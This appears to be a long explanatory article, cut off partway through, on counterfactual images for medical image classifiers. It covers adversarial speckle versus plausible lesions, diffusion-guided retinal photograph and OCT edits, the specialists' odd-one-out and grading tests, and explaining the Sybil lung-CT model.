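# Plausible counterfactual images in medical diagnosis

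## What a counterfactual image is, and why the easiest one is noise

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a real image that shows what would have to differ for a classifier to give another answer, or how a patient would look in another state of health. A classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a scan as input and outputs a diagnosis or a score for one. The output includes no explanation, and no doctor can tell from a network's millions of numerical weights why one scan was labelled "diseased" and another "healthy". One way around this is to compare a scan with a slightly different version that gets the opposite answer.

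Diabetes, for example, can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors look for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in colour photographs. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, trained classifiers to recognise the disease and then altered photographs of healthy retinas until the classifier's answer changed. The altered photographs keep the structure of the person's retina but add lesions, and the specialists who judged them could not tell them from real ones. The method can also make a photograph of a diseased retina look healthy.

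### Explaining a classifier, or simulating a patient

People make such images for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to explain a classifier. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classifier that misses a tumour in a brain scan. A clinician who knows the tumour is there may want to know how the scan would have had to look for the classifier to output "tumour". The answer is about the classifier, and if a small change that resembles no disease is enough, the clinician has learned something important about it. Kelly and colleagues therefore hold that this kind of audit does not need plausible images.

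The other purpose is to simulate a patient, which makes sense even if no classifier exists. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, ask what a subject's image would look like if one attribute were different. They have in mind pictures of how a disease will progress or what a treatment will do. Similarly, *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a way to generate lesion-free versions of mammograms.

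*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) uses causal modelling to define this second use formally. Its definition relies on a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on its own noise term. A counterfactual is computed in three steps. Abduction infers the noise terms from the actual scan. These terms represent everything particular to this patient that the named variables leave unexplained. Action sets one variable to a new value, for instance changing disease from absent to present, and removes the influence of that variable's usual causes. Prediction then recalculates the scan with the patient's noise terms unchanged. For the retina, the vessels should stay where they were and new lesions should appear. Abduction is the hard step because nobody has the true equations that lead from a person's body to a picture of it, and whatever this step fails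 to recover about the patient will be missing from the result.

### The search for the nearest image

Explaining a classifier takes much less apparatus. The usual formulation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which discusses people subject to automated decisions. In its stock example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. The applicant can use that information without knowing how the bank's model works.

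To find such statements automatically, let x be the original input, f the classifier, y′ the answer one wants, and d(x, x′) some measure of the distance between the original and a candidate x′. The computer then looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the target y′, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the input changes. This takes little computation with a neural network, because the computer can work out for every pixel at once how much brightening it would raise or lower the total. These slopes make up the gradient, and the search uses them to take many small steps that lower the total.

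The two terms correspond to two of the standard tests for a counterfactual image. Validity is whether the altered image changes the classifier's answer to the intended one. Proximity is how close the altered image stays to the original, by a stated measure of distance. The formula has no term for anatomy or disease.

Computer scientists had already been solving the same problem for several years, but to fool classifiers rather than explain them. An adversarial example is an image changed, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. To make one, an attacker looks for the smallest change to x that yields another class. Wachter and colleagues called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why these attacks do not explain the classifier's decisions. Attackers had used distance measures that favour tiny changes to very many variables,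 and the resulting images seemed to lie just outside the space of real images, so they did not describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues cautioned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until someone had found a way to characterise that space.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two problems are formally the same but reject both reasons given for the difference. They argue that a better distance measure would not help, because other researchers had fooled classifiers by altering a single pixel, the sparsest possible change. The images are not impossible either, since some still work after being printed and photographed again with a poor camera. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean, since a loan applicant already understands income, while the brightness of a single pixel means nothing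 to anybody.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) takes a third position, that an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right would therefore have counterfactuals, such as the nearest image of a 9 to a given 3, but no adversarial examples. For medicine this seems the most useful of the three accounts, because a doctor can apply it to a single picture. Suppose an image of a healthy retina is altered until the classifier labels it diseased. If a doctor now sees disease too, the classifier is right. If the doctor still sees a healthy retina, the image is an adversarial example, whatever its maker intended.

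Freiesleben also explains why the search, applied to images, nearly always returns the adversarial kind. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. There are few classes, and training images of different classes lie far apart. An image that is very close to x but belongs to another class is therefore likely to lie outside the region the training data covers, where the classifier's answer cannot be trusted.

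### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how strongly the search for a counterfactual favours noise. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies the grey level of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "diseased". Suppose the image measures 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 in total, and every weight has size 0.001 per grey level, positive at some pixels and negative at others.

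Shifting every pixel by one grey level, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, would be invisible on an ordinary image with 256 grey levels. Each pixel adds 0.001 to the score, but there are 262,144 of them, so the score rises by 262. The Euclidean length of this change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is 512.

By comparison, a radiologist would recognise a lesion made by brightening a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 50 grey levels. If all the weights in the patch are positive, so that every pixel helps, the score rises by 400 × 50 × 0.001 = 20, and the Euclidean length of the change is 1,000. That is about twice the length of the invisible speckle, for less than a tenth of the effect on the score. The speckle is therefore about 26 times as efficient per unit of length, and a search that minimises Euclidean distance will never produce the lesion.

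The third measure in the table below is the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the pixel changes without squaring them. The middle row is a weaker speckle that has the same effect on the score as the lesion.

| Change to the image | Pixels changed | Rise in score | Euclidean length | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1 grey level | 262,144 | 262 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 20,000 scattered pixels by 1 grey level | 20,000 | 20 | 141 | 20,000 |
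| A 20 by 20 lesion by 50 grey levels | 400 | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Under L1, every change requires 1,000 units of distance per point of score, so the speckle loses its advantage but the lesion does not gain one. The choice of distance therefore matters a great deal, as Wachter and colleagues said when they recommended a form of L1 because it tends to alter few variables. Once the weights differ, as they do in any real classifier, the search will favour the pixels with the largest weights, which need not be next to each other. L1 does not reward spatial coherence, meaning changed pixels that form connected regions and fit the anatomy.

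The example follows the reasoning of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n pixels changes by ε and the average weight has size m, a linear score can grow by ε × m × n. In a larger image the score can therefore change more, though each pixel still changes by only ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

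Such a change looks like noise, but it isn't random. If the signs in the worked example were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.5, whereas the aligned pattern moves it by 262. Each pixel's change matches a weight, so in that sense the pattern is an accurate picture of the classifier, but a clinician can do nothing with it.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute whether this argument explains their weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks behave linearly enough for it to apply. Freiesleben lists researchers who disagree, including Tanay and Griffin, who showed in 2016 that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the weakness, and Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that the patterns are real regularities in the data that people don't use. The weakness itself is well established, including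 in medical imaging. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports on a network that detects faint objects in CT scans of a phantom, an artificial test body. Changes invisible to the eye caused it to misclassify up to 75% of the images.

### Robust classifiers

There are two general remedies. One changes the classifier, and the other restricts the images that the search may propose.

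To make a classifier robust, its developers train it on adversarial examples. At each training step, the computer finds the small perturbation that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with a toy problem. One feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time. Each of many other features barely predicts the label, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on this average, so an attacker can push accuracy below 1% by shifting every weak feature slightly, much as the speckle above does. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the one strong feature and stays 95% accurate under attack.

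Robust training improves counterfactual images as a by-product. Since small scattered pixel changes no longer move the score, the search has to change something large in the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe how pushing the pixels of an everyday photograph towards a target class gives a grainy copy of the original with an ordinary network, but an image that resembles the target class with a robust one.

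Adversarial training can reduce accuracy, which drops from 99% to 95% in the toy problem. Ilanchezian and colleagues also saw a considerable drop with their retinal classifiers, though the CT network just described became more robust without losing performance. Even when accuracy holds up, a hospital that wants to understand the classifier it already has learns little from images made with a different one.

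### Generators

The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and search only among images that look like real ones. This requires a generator, a model trained to produce images that resemble its training images. There are three common kinds of generator.

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that list. The variational autoencoder, the version usually used to generate new images, also arranges these lists so that neighbouring ones decode to similar images, though its images tend to be blurry.

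A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other tries to tell those images from real ones. GANs can produce sharp images, but they are often unstable to train, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to training images step by step until only noise remains, and teaching a network to undo one step at a time. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image, or a scan with only some noise added into a variation on that scan.

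Developers can attach a classifier to any of these models. With an autoencoder or a GAN, the search moves through the short lists of numbers, and the decoder or generator turns each candidate into a picture. With a diffusion model, the classifier's gradient can nudge each denoising step towards the target class. Either way, the model is unlikely to produce single-grey-level speckle, so the search has to change the classifier's answer in some other way.

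Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, show the idea in its plainest form, since they keep the adversarial attack and put a filter in front of the classifier. The filter is a diffusion model. It adds a little noise to the candidate image (for one set of face photographs, 5 steps out of a possible 50) and then removes it again, which wipes out fine speckle and leaves larger structures standing. The attack minimises

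L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where F is the filter and L is the penalty for missing the target class. Because the classifier receives only the filtered image, a perturbation that the filter erases earns nothing, and the attack has to work through changes that survive, such as a different mouth or an older skin.

The filter also changes things that are irrelevant to the answer, such as a person's hair when the target is a smile. So in a second stage, the computer marks the areas that changed most, widens them a little, and regenerates only those areas, keeping the original pixels everywhere else. On face photographs, the classifier gave the intended answer for more than 99% of the finished images, with no change to its weights. The choice between L1 and Euclidean distance mattered less than in the worked example, though L1 still gave small local edits and Euclidean distance gave broader ones.

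Jeanneret and colleagues worked with faces, road scenes and pictures of animals. Their images suggested that frowning makes one classifier more likely to output "old", so they photographed a person before and after a frown, and the classifier's output changed. This kind of check is rarely possible in medicine because researchers can't, for example, give a patient a nodule to compare the scans.

Medical versions follow the same plan on larger images. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compresses a 512 by 512 skin photograph or chest X-ray with an autoencoder and runs the diffusion model on the compressed version. At each step, it allows changes only in the 20 or 30% of positions to which the classifier is most sensitive. It then enlarges these positions so that they merge into regions, which gives the changes some spatial coherence from the start.

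### Judging the result

Validity and proximity are the easiest to measure of the criteria researchers use to judge these images. For edits between melanomas and harmless moles, Zeng and colleagues report that 96.6% of their altered images got the intended answer. But invisible speckle could do as well, and it would score better than any edited lesion on Euclidean proximity.

An altered image is realistic if it could pass for a real scan. Developers usually measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a batch of altered images with those of a batch of real ones. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the usual way of calculating it is biased. Most pixels in a counterfactual image are unchanged from the original, so the images score as more realistic than they should.

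Asking a doctor is better, provided the doctor also rates real scans. For the lesion-free mammograms, a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real images without knowing which were which. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* reports that both kinds often got middling ratings of 2 or 3, with the altered ones slightly lower. Without the real images for comparison, those ratings would have suggested that the generator had failed.

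Plausibility is the narrower requirement that the change could occur in this patient through disease, recovery or treatment. Machine-learning papers often use the word more loosely. Oueslati and colleagues, for example, count an image as plausible if it lies among real images and is not an outlier, which amounts to realism. A scan altered by one grey level of noise is realistic because it looks the same as the original, but it is not plausible because no disease changes a body in that way.

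A counterfactual image is faithful if its changes show what the classifier uses, not what the image generator added. Noise does well on this test, but a realistic image may not. Suppose a classifier responds mainly to a faint texture across the whole image, and the generator can rarely change that texture without also drawing a lesion. The altered image will then show a lesion, and a doctor will conclude that the classifier looks for lesions. This worry underlies Kelly and colleagues' complaint that one black box is being used to explain another.

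Opinions differ on what to do when faithfulness and plausibility conflict. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) puts faithfulness first and aims for images only as plausible as the patterns the classifier has learned. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) makes learning plausible patterns a goal of training, and calls a model explainable to the extent that its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible and something a user could act on.

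An image can also be entirely realistic and still wrong for the patient. Posada and colleagues found this with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to make a cross-section of the retina. Their patients had age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, and many had scans from several visits. The researchers compared three ways of editing a scan to match a written description of another state of the disease. All three produced high-quality images and made the intended change about equally often.

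Four clinically trained readers then each judged whether the two scans in a pair came from the same eye. Each reader saw 240 pairs, 60 for each of the three editing methods and 60 with only real scans. One method adds noise to the scan and then removes it under the new description. The readers more often judged that its edited scans showed a different eye. The researchers had tuned the version that made these edits only for realism and successful editing. With the other two methods, the readers did about as well as on real pairs.

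The edits to those scans failed at identity preservation, which means leaving unchanged everything about the patient that should stay the same. Proximity does not detect this failure. In these scans an eye's identity lies in small features such as the thickness of the retinal layers and the position of blood vessels. An edit can alter these while changing very few pixels, whereas real disease in the same eye may change a great many. When Posada and colleagues included identity among the tuning criteria, they ended up with a weaker editing setting for that method, which kept the eye recognisable far more often with little loss of realism.

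## Retinal photographs: can eye specialists spot the altered image?

Posada's readers compared two scans that were supposed to show the same eye. Ilanchezian and colleagues gave eye specialists the simpler task of picking out an altered photograph of the retina from real ones. The method they tested replaced an earlier one from the same group at the University of Tübingen, and much of the new design responds to the earlier method's faults.

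### Lesions hidden under blood vessels

Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, altered photographs without a generator. They searched the images within a fixed distance of the original for the one to which the classifier gave the highest probability of the target class. To measure distance, they raised the size of each pixel's change to a power p, added up the results and took the p-th root, which gives the L1 distance at p = 1 and the Euclidean distance at p = 2. A low p favours a few large changes, and a high p favours many moderate ones. At p = 1.5 the altered retinas looked like cartoons of the disease, while at p = 4 they looked more natural. The group calls all these images sparse counterfactuals, although the p = 4 images, which it later showed to specialists, are not sparse.

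With an ordinary or "plain" classifier, such a search mostly finds the scattered changes described earlier, so the researchers needed a robust one. The robust classifier was only 78.4% accurate, compared with 89.5% for the plain one, so they averaged the two classifiers' probabilities. The average was 89.7% accurate, and the images made with it showed recognisable lesions.

Turning a diseased retina into a healthy one was harder. The search often added blood vessels over the lesions. Healthy retinas are full of vessels, so adding one over a haemorrhage can lower the disease score, and nothing in the formula prevents this. But haemorrhages don't heal that way. Some of the other altered images had yellow spots.

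Boreiko and colleagues nevertheless saw an advantage in working without a generator. The images depend only on the classifier, so what a GAN has learned about normal retinas cannot "hide" the classifier's undesired behaviour. Their next method gave up this protection to make the images more realistic.

### Adding a diffusion model

The new method has four parts: a diffusion model, a classifier that steers it, a penalty for differing from the original image, and a second classifier that corrects the steering.

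Ilanchezian and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 46,921 photographs from a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, and added 2,631 from two other collections to get more diseased eyes. They gave the model no disease labels. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022), which developed the method on everyday photographs, had also left out class labels, so that everything specific to a class would have to come from the classifier.

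To alter a photograph, the computer first adds noise to it, stopping at step 500 of 1,000. With the usual noise schedule, the original then has a little over a quarter of its contrast and is covered by heavy noise, which leaves only the rough layout of the retina visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in new fine detail.

At each step the model predicts the average, μ, and spread, Σ, of the slightly cleaner images that could come next, and draws one at random. Classifier guidance shifts μ towards the target class before the draw. The classifier was trained only on clean photographs, so the computer first estimates the finished image by subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy one. It passes this estimate to the classifier and calculates the gradient, g, which shows how to change the pixels to make "diseased" more probable.

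Guidance alone could produce any diseased retina, including somebody else's. The computer therefore calculates a second gradient, h, which points away from the original photograph, and subtracts it. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the study, give the new average as

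μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · (λc · g/‖g‖ − λd · h/‖h‖)

The double bars stand for length. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction, so the weights λc (for the classifier) and λd (for the distance penalty) have much the same effect on every photograph. Augustin and colleagues found that an older method without this step needed its weights tuned for each image.

### Why a plain classifier is not enough

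When the researchers steered the diffusion model with the plain classifier alone, healthy retinas gained barely noticeable lesions or none. Small scattered changes are enough to change that classifier's score, and the distance penalty discourages larger ones. Augustin and colleagues saw the same with everyday photographs, where the results resembled adversarial examples even though a diffusion model had produced them.

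Removing lesions was easier. The diffusion model did it with the plain classifier too, perhaps because it generates mostly normal tissue by default from a noisy retinal image.

A robust classifier's gradient produces clear, realistic lesions, but the classifier is less accurate. The robust version classified 90.0% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 92.4% for the plain one. The gap looks small because about 89.5% of the test photographs counted as normal (the researchers grouped healthy eyes with mild disease), so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 89.5%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on normal and diseased eyes, fell from 80.7% to 74.4%. If both measures come from the full test set, the plain classifier detected about 66% of the diseased eyes and the robust one about 55%, which is too large a loss for a clinic to accept in exchange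 for better images.

### Cone projection

Augustin and colleagues' solution was to use both classifiers. The plain classifier's gradient is like an arrow, and all the directions within 30 degrees of it form a cone around it. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside this cone, the computer uses it unchanged, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest direction on the cone's surface.

A small step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the plain classifier's gradient raises that classifier's score. At 30 degrees, the score rises 87% as much as it would for a step of the same length along the gradient. The step also has a part at right angles to the gradient, half as long as the step itself. This part comes from the robust classifier and, to a first approximation, has no effect on the plain classifier's score.

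This matters a great deal if the picture is meant to explain the plain classifier, because the visible part of a lesion may come from the sideways component. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured how often the cone is used. On 100 everyday images, the two gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of the pairs, so the computer was bending the robust classifier's gradient nearly all the time. The paper concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the explained classifier alone.

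Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with a network whose weights were random, so its gradient carried no information about any class. With cone projection, other trained classifiers still assigned between 14% and 23% of the altered images to the target class, compared with 4% or less without it. The robust classifier must therefore have supplied the features.

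The same experiments by Väth and colleagues show why researchers use the cone. With it, one accurate but non-robust network classified 95% of its altered images as intended, and the other trained classifiers did so for 28% to 54%, depending on the classifier. Without the cone, the network still classified 83% of its images as intended, but the other classifiers agreed on only 1% to 20%, so most of the images were adversarial examples.

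Ilanchezian and colleagues varied the angle of the cone on retinas. At 1, 5 and 15 degrees, no signs of disease appeared on healthy photographs. Lesions appeared only with wider cones, so the researchers concluded that the robust classifier plays a significant role. I think this is the weakest point of the method as an explanation, because the plain classifier classifies the lesions as disease but its own gradient did not produce them. The older averaging approach was better here, since it explained the combined classifier, which is the one a clinic would actually have used.

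### How far the image may move from the original

The distance penalty controls how much of the patient's own retina remains in the altered image. Ilanchezian and colleagues varied its weight, λd, and counted how often the classifier's label changed as intended.

| Weight of the distance penalty | Healthy to diseased: label changed | Diseased to healthy: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 73% |
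| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 94% |

Adding disease takes only a few small lesions, so it works even under a strong penalty. Removing disease means clearing every lesion, and in severe cases these are spread over the whole retina. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.2 cleared the lesions in most eyes, but it heavily altered the blood vessels and left some lesions in a few of the most advanced cases.

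The researchers chose 0.5 over 0.3, and say they judged this by eye. They also noticed that some vessels became straighter and less spotty at the low setting. Diabetic retinopathy affects the vessels, so part of this change could be the removal of disease. It could equally be damage to features that identify the patient, and the altered photograph alone is not enough to tell which.

### The odd-one-out test

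Each question showed three photographs with the same diagnosis, two real and one altered, and the reader had to find the altered one. If the diagnosis was diabetic retinopathy, the altered photograph had originally shown a healthy eye. The images disappeared after 20 seconds. A reader who guessed would be right 33% of the time.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images each answered 80 questions, 40 with sparse counterfactuals and 40 with diffusion ones. The ophthalmologists found the sparse images 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. For the diffusion images, the ten readers together were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). Ophthalmologists with long experience did no better than the others.

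Some of the 36.3% are lucky guesses. If readers either recognise an altered image or pick at random, they recognised about 4% of the diffusion images, or about 12% at the upper end of the interval. By the same calculation, the ophthalmologists recognised 86% of the sparse images. Altered images of healthy retinas were easier to find than those of diseased ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model smooths the retina where it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them.

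Asking readers to choose the one right answer from three images has an advantage over asking whether a single image is real, because how suspicious a reader is doesn't affect the result. *RetinaLogos* (2025) describes a system that generates retinal photographs from written captions, and reports that experts took 62.07% of them for real. In *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, two ophthalmologists identified 41.3% of the synthetic photographs. These figures mean little without knowing how often the same readers call a real photograph fake, since a suspicious reader will catch more fakes but also reject more real images.

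Specialists in other fields also find images from older generators easier to spot. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* reports that clinicians recognised images from CycleGAN, a GAN that translates images from one style into another, almost every time. But they mistook more than three-quarters of the diffusion images for real or lightly processed ones.

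### Who took part, and which images they saw

Three of the study's participants, one ophthalmologist and two of the four AI researchers, are also among its authors. It is hard to say which way this pushed the result, because authors know what artefacts their method tends to leave, which should help them, but also have a stake in the images passing as real. The ophthalmologists as a group were also close to chance, so the two AI researchers cannot account for the whole result. The methods section lists seven ophthalmologists, but the results section lists six.

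The choice of images probably matters more. The researchers began with 200 photographs and kept the 158 that the classifier had labelled correctly and whose altered versions it assigned to the target class with a confidence above 0.5. Of the 42 they discarded, 27 were photographs whose originals the classifier had mislabelled. Discarding failed alterations is reasonable, and Väth and colleagues recommend it, but the test also left out altered versions of misclassified photographs, the cases in which a doctor would most want an explanation.

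All the photographs measured 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than the images a retinal camera records. The earliest sign of the disease is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, which may be only a pixel or two wide in photographs this small. Specialists might find flaws in larger images that they could not have seen here.

The readers also never saw the patient's original photograph. The two real images in each question came from the dataset and served only as examples of the same diagnosis. A reader could therefore notice an unnatural vessel, but not a natural-looking one in the wrong place.

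### The grading test

The 2023 version of the study tested only realism, while the 2025 version also tests whether the changes are meaningful to doctors. Five ophthalmologists looked at 40 photographs and decided whether each showed referable disease, meaning retinopathy serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. Ten were unaltered photographs of healthy eyes, ten were unaltered photographs of diseased eyes, ten showed diseased eyes altered to look healthy, and ten showed healthy eyes altered to look diseased.

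The ophthalmologists' answers matched the label for 81% of the real photographs and a similar share of the altered ones (78%). The label of an altered photograph was the class the computer had aimed for. Comparing the doctors' answers with that class is close to the check that Freiesleben's account suggests, and most of the altered images passed it.

However, the test was small, with only 100 judgements behind each percentage, so the confidence interval for the difference is wide. If the rate for real photographs is 81%, the true rate for altered ones could be between about 64% and 88%. The result is consistent with both no difference and a loss that would matter in a clinic.

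The researchers had also selected the 20 altered images for realism. More than five readers in the odd-one-out test had taken each one for real. This criterion was fairly lenient, since about four in five images would have met it if ten readers had picked at random. The selection removed the worst images, so the 78% describes the method's better output and not a typical sample, but the selection is unlikely to have created the result by itself.

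The altered images were also at a disadvantage because the method tends to draw small and medium-sized lesions, so none of the altered eyes had extreme disease. The real ones included a few severe cases, which are easy to grade.

### Cross-sections of the retina

The group repeated the odd-one-out test with optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, the cross-sectional images that Posada and colleagues also used. The classifier sorted the scans into four classes: healthy eyes, abnormal vessels growing under the retina, deposits called drusen, and swelling caused by diabetes. All 80 questions used diffusion counterfactuals, 20 for each class.

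This time the ophthalmologists beat chance in every class. They did best on scans altered to look healthy, with 66.7% accuracy, which means they recognised about half of those scans. The AI researchers did worse, probably because they knew less about these diseases.

The ophthalmologists and the researchers found specific faults in the altered scans. Drusen push the layer above them into irregular bumps, but the model drew waves that were too regular. When making a swollen retina look healthy, it replaced the fluid-filled cavities with the right texture but left the retina too thick. Doctors judge retinal health partly by thickness, so the scan looked wrong.

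Early diabetic damage appears in a photograph as small separate spots, which the model can add or remove without changing the rest of the image, whereas advanced disease in a cross-section changes the shape of whole layers. Most of the diseased scans in the training data showed advanced disease, so the training data also contained few examples of the stages in between.

Ilanchezian and colleagues also raise the possibility that the classifier learned to recognise disease by texture and ignore thickness, since texture was enough to separate healthy scans from such extreme cases. If so, the unconvincing scan accurately shows what the classifier uses, and a more realistic generator would have hidden this shortcut. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a failure of the diffusion model. Telling them apart would require changing only the thickness in real scans and checking whether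 the classifier's answer changes.

Other researchers have had better results with OCT. *Assessment of synthetic post-therapeutic OCT images using the generative adversarial network* describes a GAN that produces the scan an eye might show after treatment for a blocked retinal vein. Two retinal specialists correctly told real scans from synthetic ones 56% and 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is less demanding than the odd-one-out task because it had only two readers, and they had no pair of real scans to compare each fake against.

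### A realistic eye, but whose?

The odd-one-out test shows that the altered image could be somebody's retina, and the grading test shows that doctors usually see the intended diagnosis in it. To be plausible, the image must also show how this patient's own eye could come to look, and neither test checked that.

An altered photograph must still show the same eye. Ilanchezian and colleagues report that the vessels, the optic disc and the macula (the area of sharpest vision) were largely preserved, but they judged this by eye. Their method starts from a partly noised image, as does the method that lost the patient's identity most often in Posada's experiments, though that one lacks the distance penalty. Vessels are much easier to see in a photograph than in a cross-section, so the photographs may well preserve identity better. Posada and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two scans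 show the same eye, and a similar network could check this without much difficulty by comparing each altered photograph with its original.

A plausible counterfactual must also show the lesions this eye would develop. When the researchers used five grades of disease instead of two, the model drew convincing signs of mild and moderate retinopathy. For the two most advanced grades, it usually added a couple of scattered haemorrhages but left out the new vessels and heavy bleeding that define late disease. The plain classifier gave these images a probability below 25% for the intended grade. The training set had 38,502 healthy photographs but only 238 of the severe grade and 242 of the most advanced, proliferative grade. A sign may therefore be missing because the classifier does not use it, or because the generator or the classifier was trained on too few examples.

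In *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images*, Schmidt, Berens and Müller (2026), from the same university, generated images without a guiding classifier. They gave the diffusion model the severity of the disease as a number from 0 to 4, so that it could also produce stages in between, such as 1.5. A separate network described the eye's anatomy, and the model kept to that description as it raised the severity. The vessels, optic disc and macula stayed largely the same as lesions accumulated. The images don't explain a classifier's decisions, because no classifier was used to make them. No doctor has yet assessed them.

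An automatic grader agreed more closely with the intended grades of the generated photographs than with the labels of real ones, scoring 0.87 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the real labels may contain many errors, or that the generator exaggerates the most typical features of each grade. In the latter case, the images would be realistic and easy to grade, but more clear-cut than the disease in most patients.

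Ilanchezian and colleagues propose showing patients with diabetes how good or poor blood sugar control could affect their own eyes. But the model had no information about blood sugar or treatment, and it learned from separate photographs, not from the same eyes followed over the years. Such a picture shows the patient's retina with lesions that are common in other people with the disease, and a patient could easily mistake the picture for a forecast.

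## Lung CT: scattered speckle against a change confined to the nodule

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, so a believable change to a lung tumour must fit the anatomy within each slice and continue from one slice to the next. Two teams that share three members have made such changes to explain the same classifier, Sybil.

Sybil takes one low-dose CT scan, the kind used for screening, and outputs the person's risk of lung cancer over the next one to six years. Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) trained it on scans from a large US screening trial, without any information about age or smoking. On 6,282 held-out scans, the area under the curve for cancer within one year was 0.92, meaning that Sybil scored a person who developed cancer in that time higher than one who did not in 92% of such pairs. The area under the curve was 0.86 at a hospital in Boston and 0.94 at one in Taiwan.

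Sybil did much worse on a group of hospital patients with persistent nodules, which are small, usually harmless lumps in the lung. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports 0.666 for them. Many had been scanned with contrast dye, unlike the people in Sybil's training data, but excluding those patients raised the figure only to 0.678. So a doctor who sees a high score has good reason to ask whether it comes from the nodule or from something else in the scan.

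The network processes the whole scan in three dimensions and then summarises it in two ways. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest responses, while attention gives each region a weight. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that the developers trained the attention part to match boxes marking known cancers, and that Sybil's output is the average of five separately trained versions.

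### Why changing single voxels gives speckle

A voxel is the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A scan with 200 slices of 512 by 512 has about 52 million voxels, and a round nodule 8 mm across fills only a few hundred of them. In the earlier worked example, an invisible shift of one grey level across a single slice raised a linear score by 262. With the same weights, shifting all 200 slices would raise it 200 times as much, while the nodule stays the same size. A search over voxels is therefore even more likely to produce speckle in three dimensions than in two.

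The networks' design makes the speckle worse. Many shrink the image by moving a small filter two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel meets only one of the weights, so even for a completely uniform image the filter creates a regular pattern in the gradient, with −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the other three. Max-pooling has a similar effect because it passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, which concentrates the gradient on isolated pixels. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies max-pooling as a main source of such fine patterns, and found a similar trend in an untrained network.

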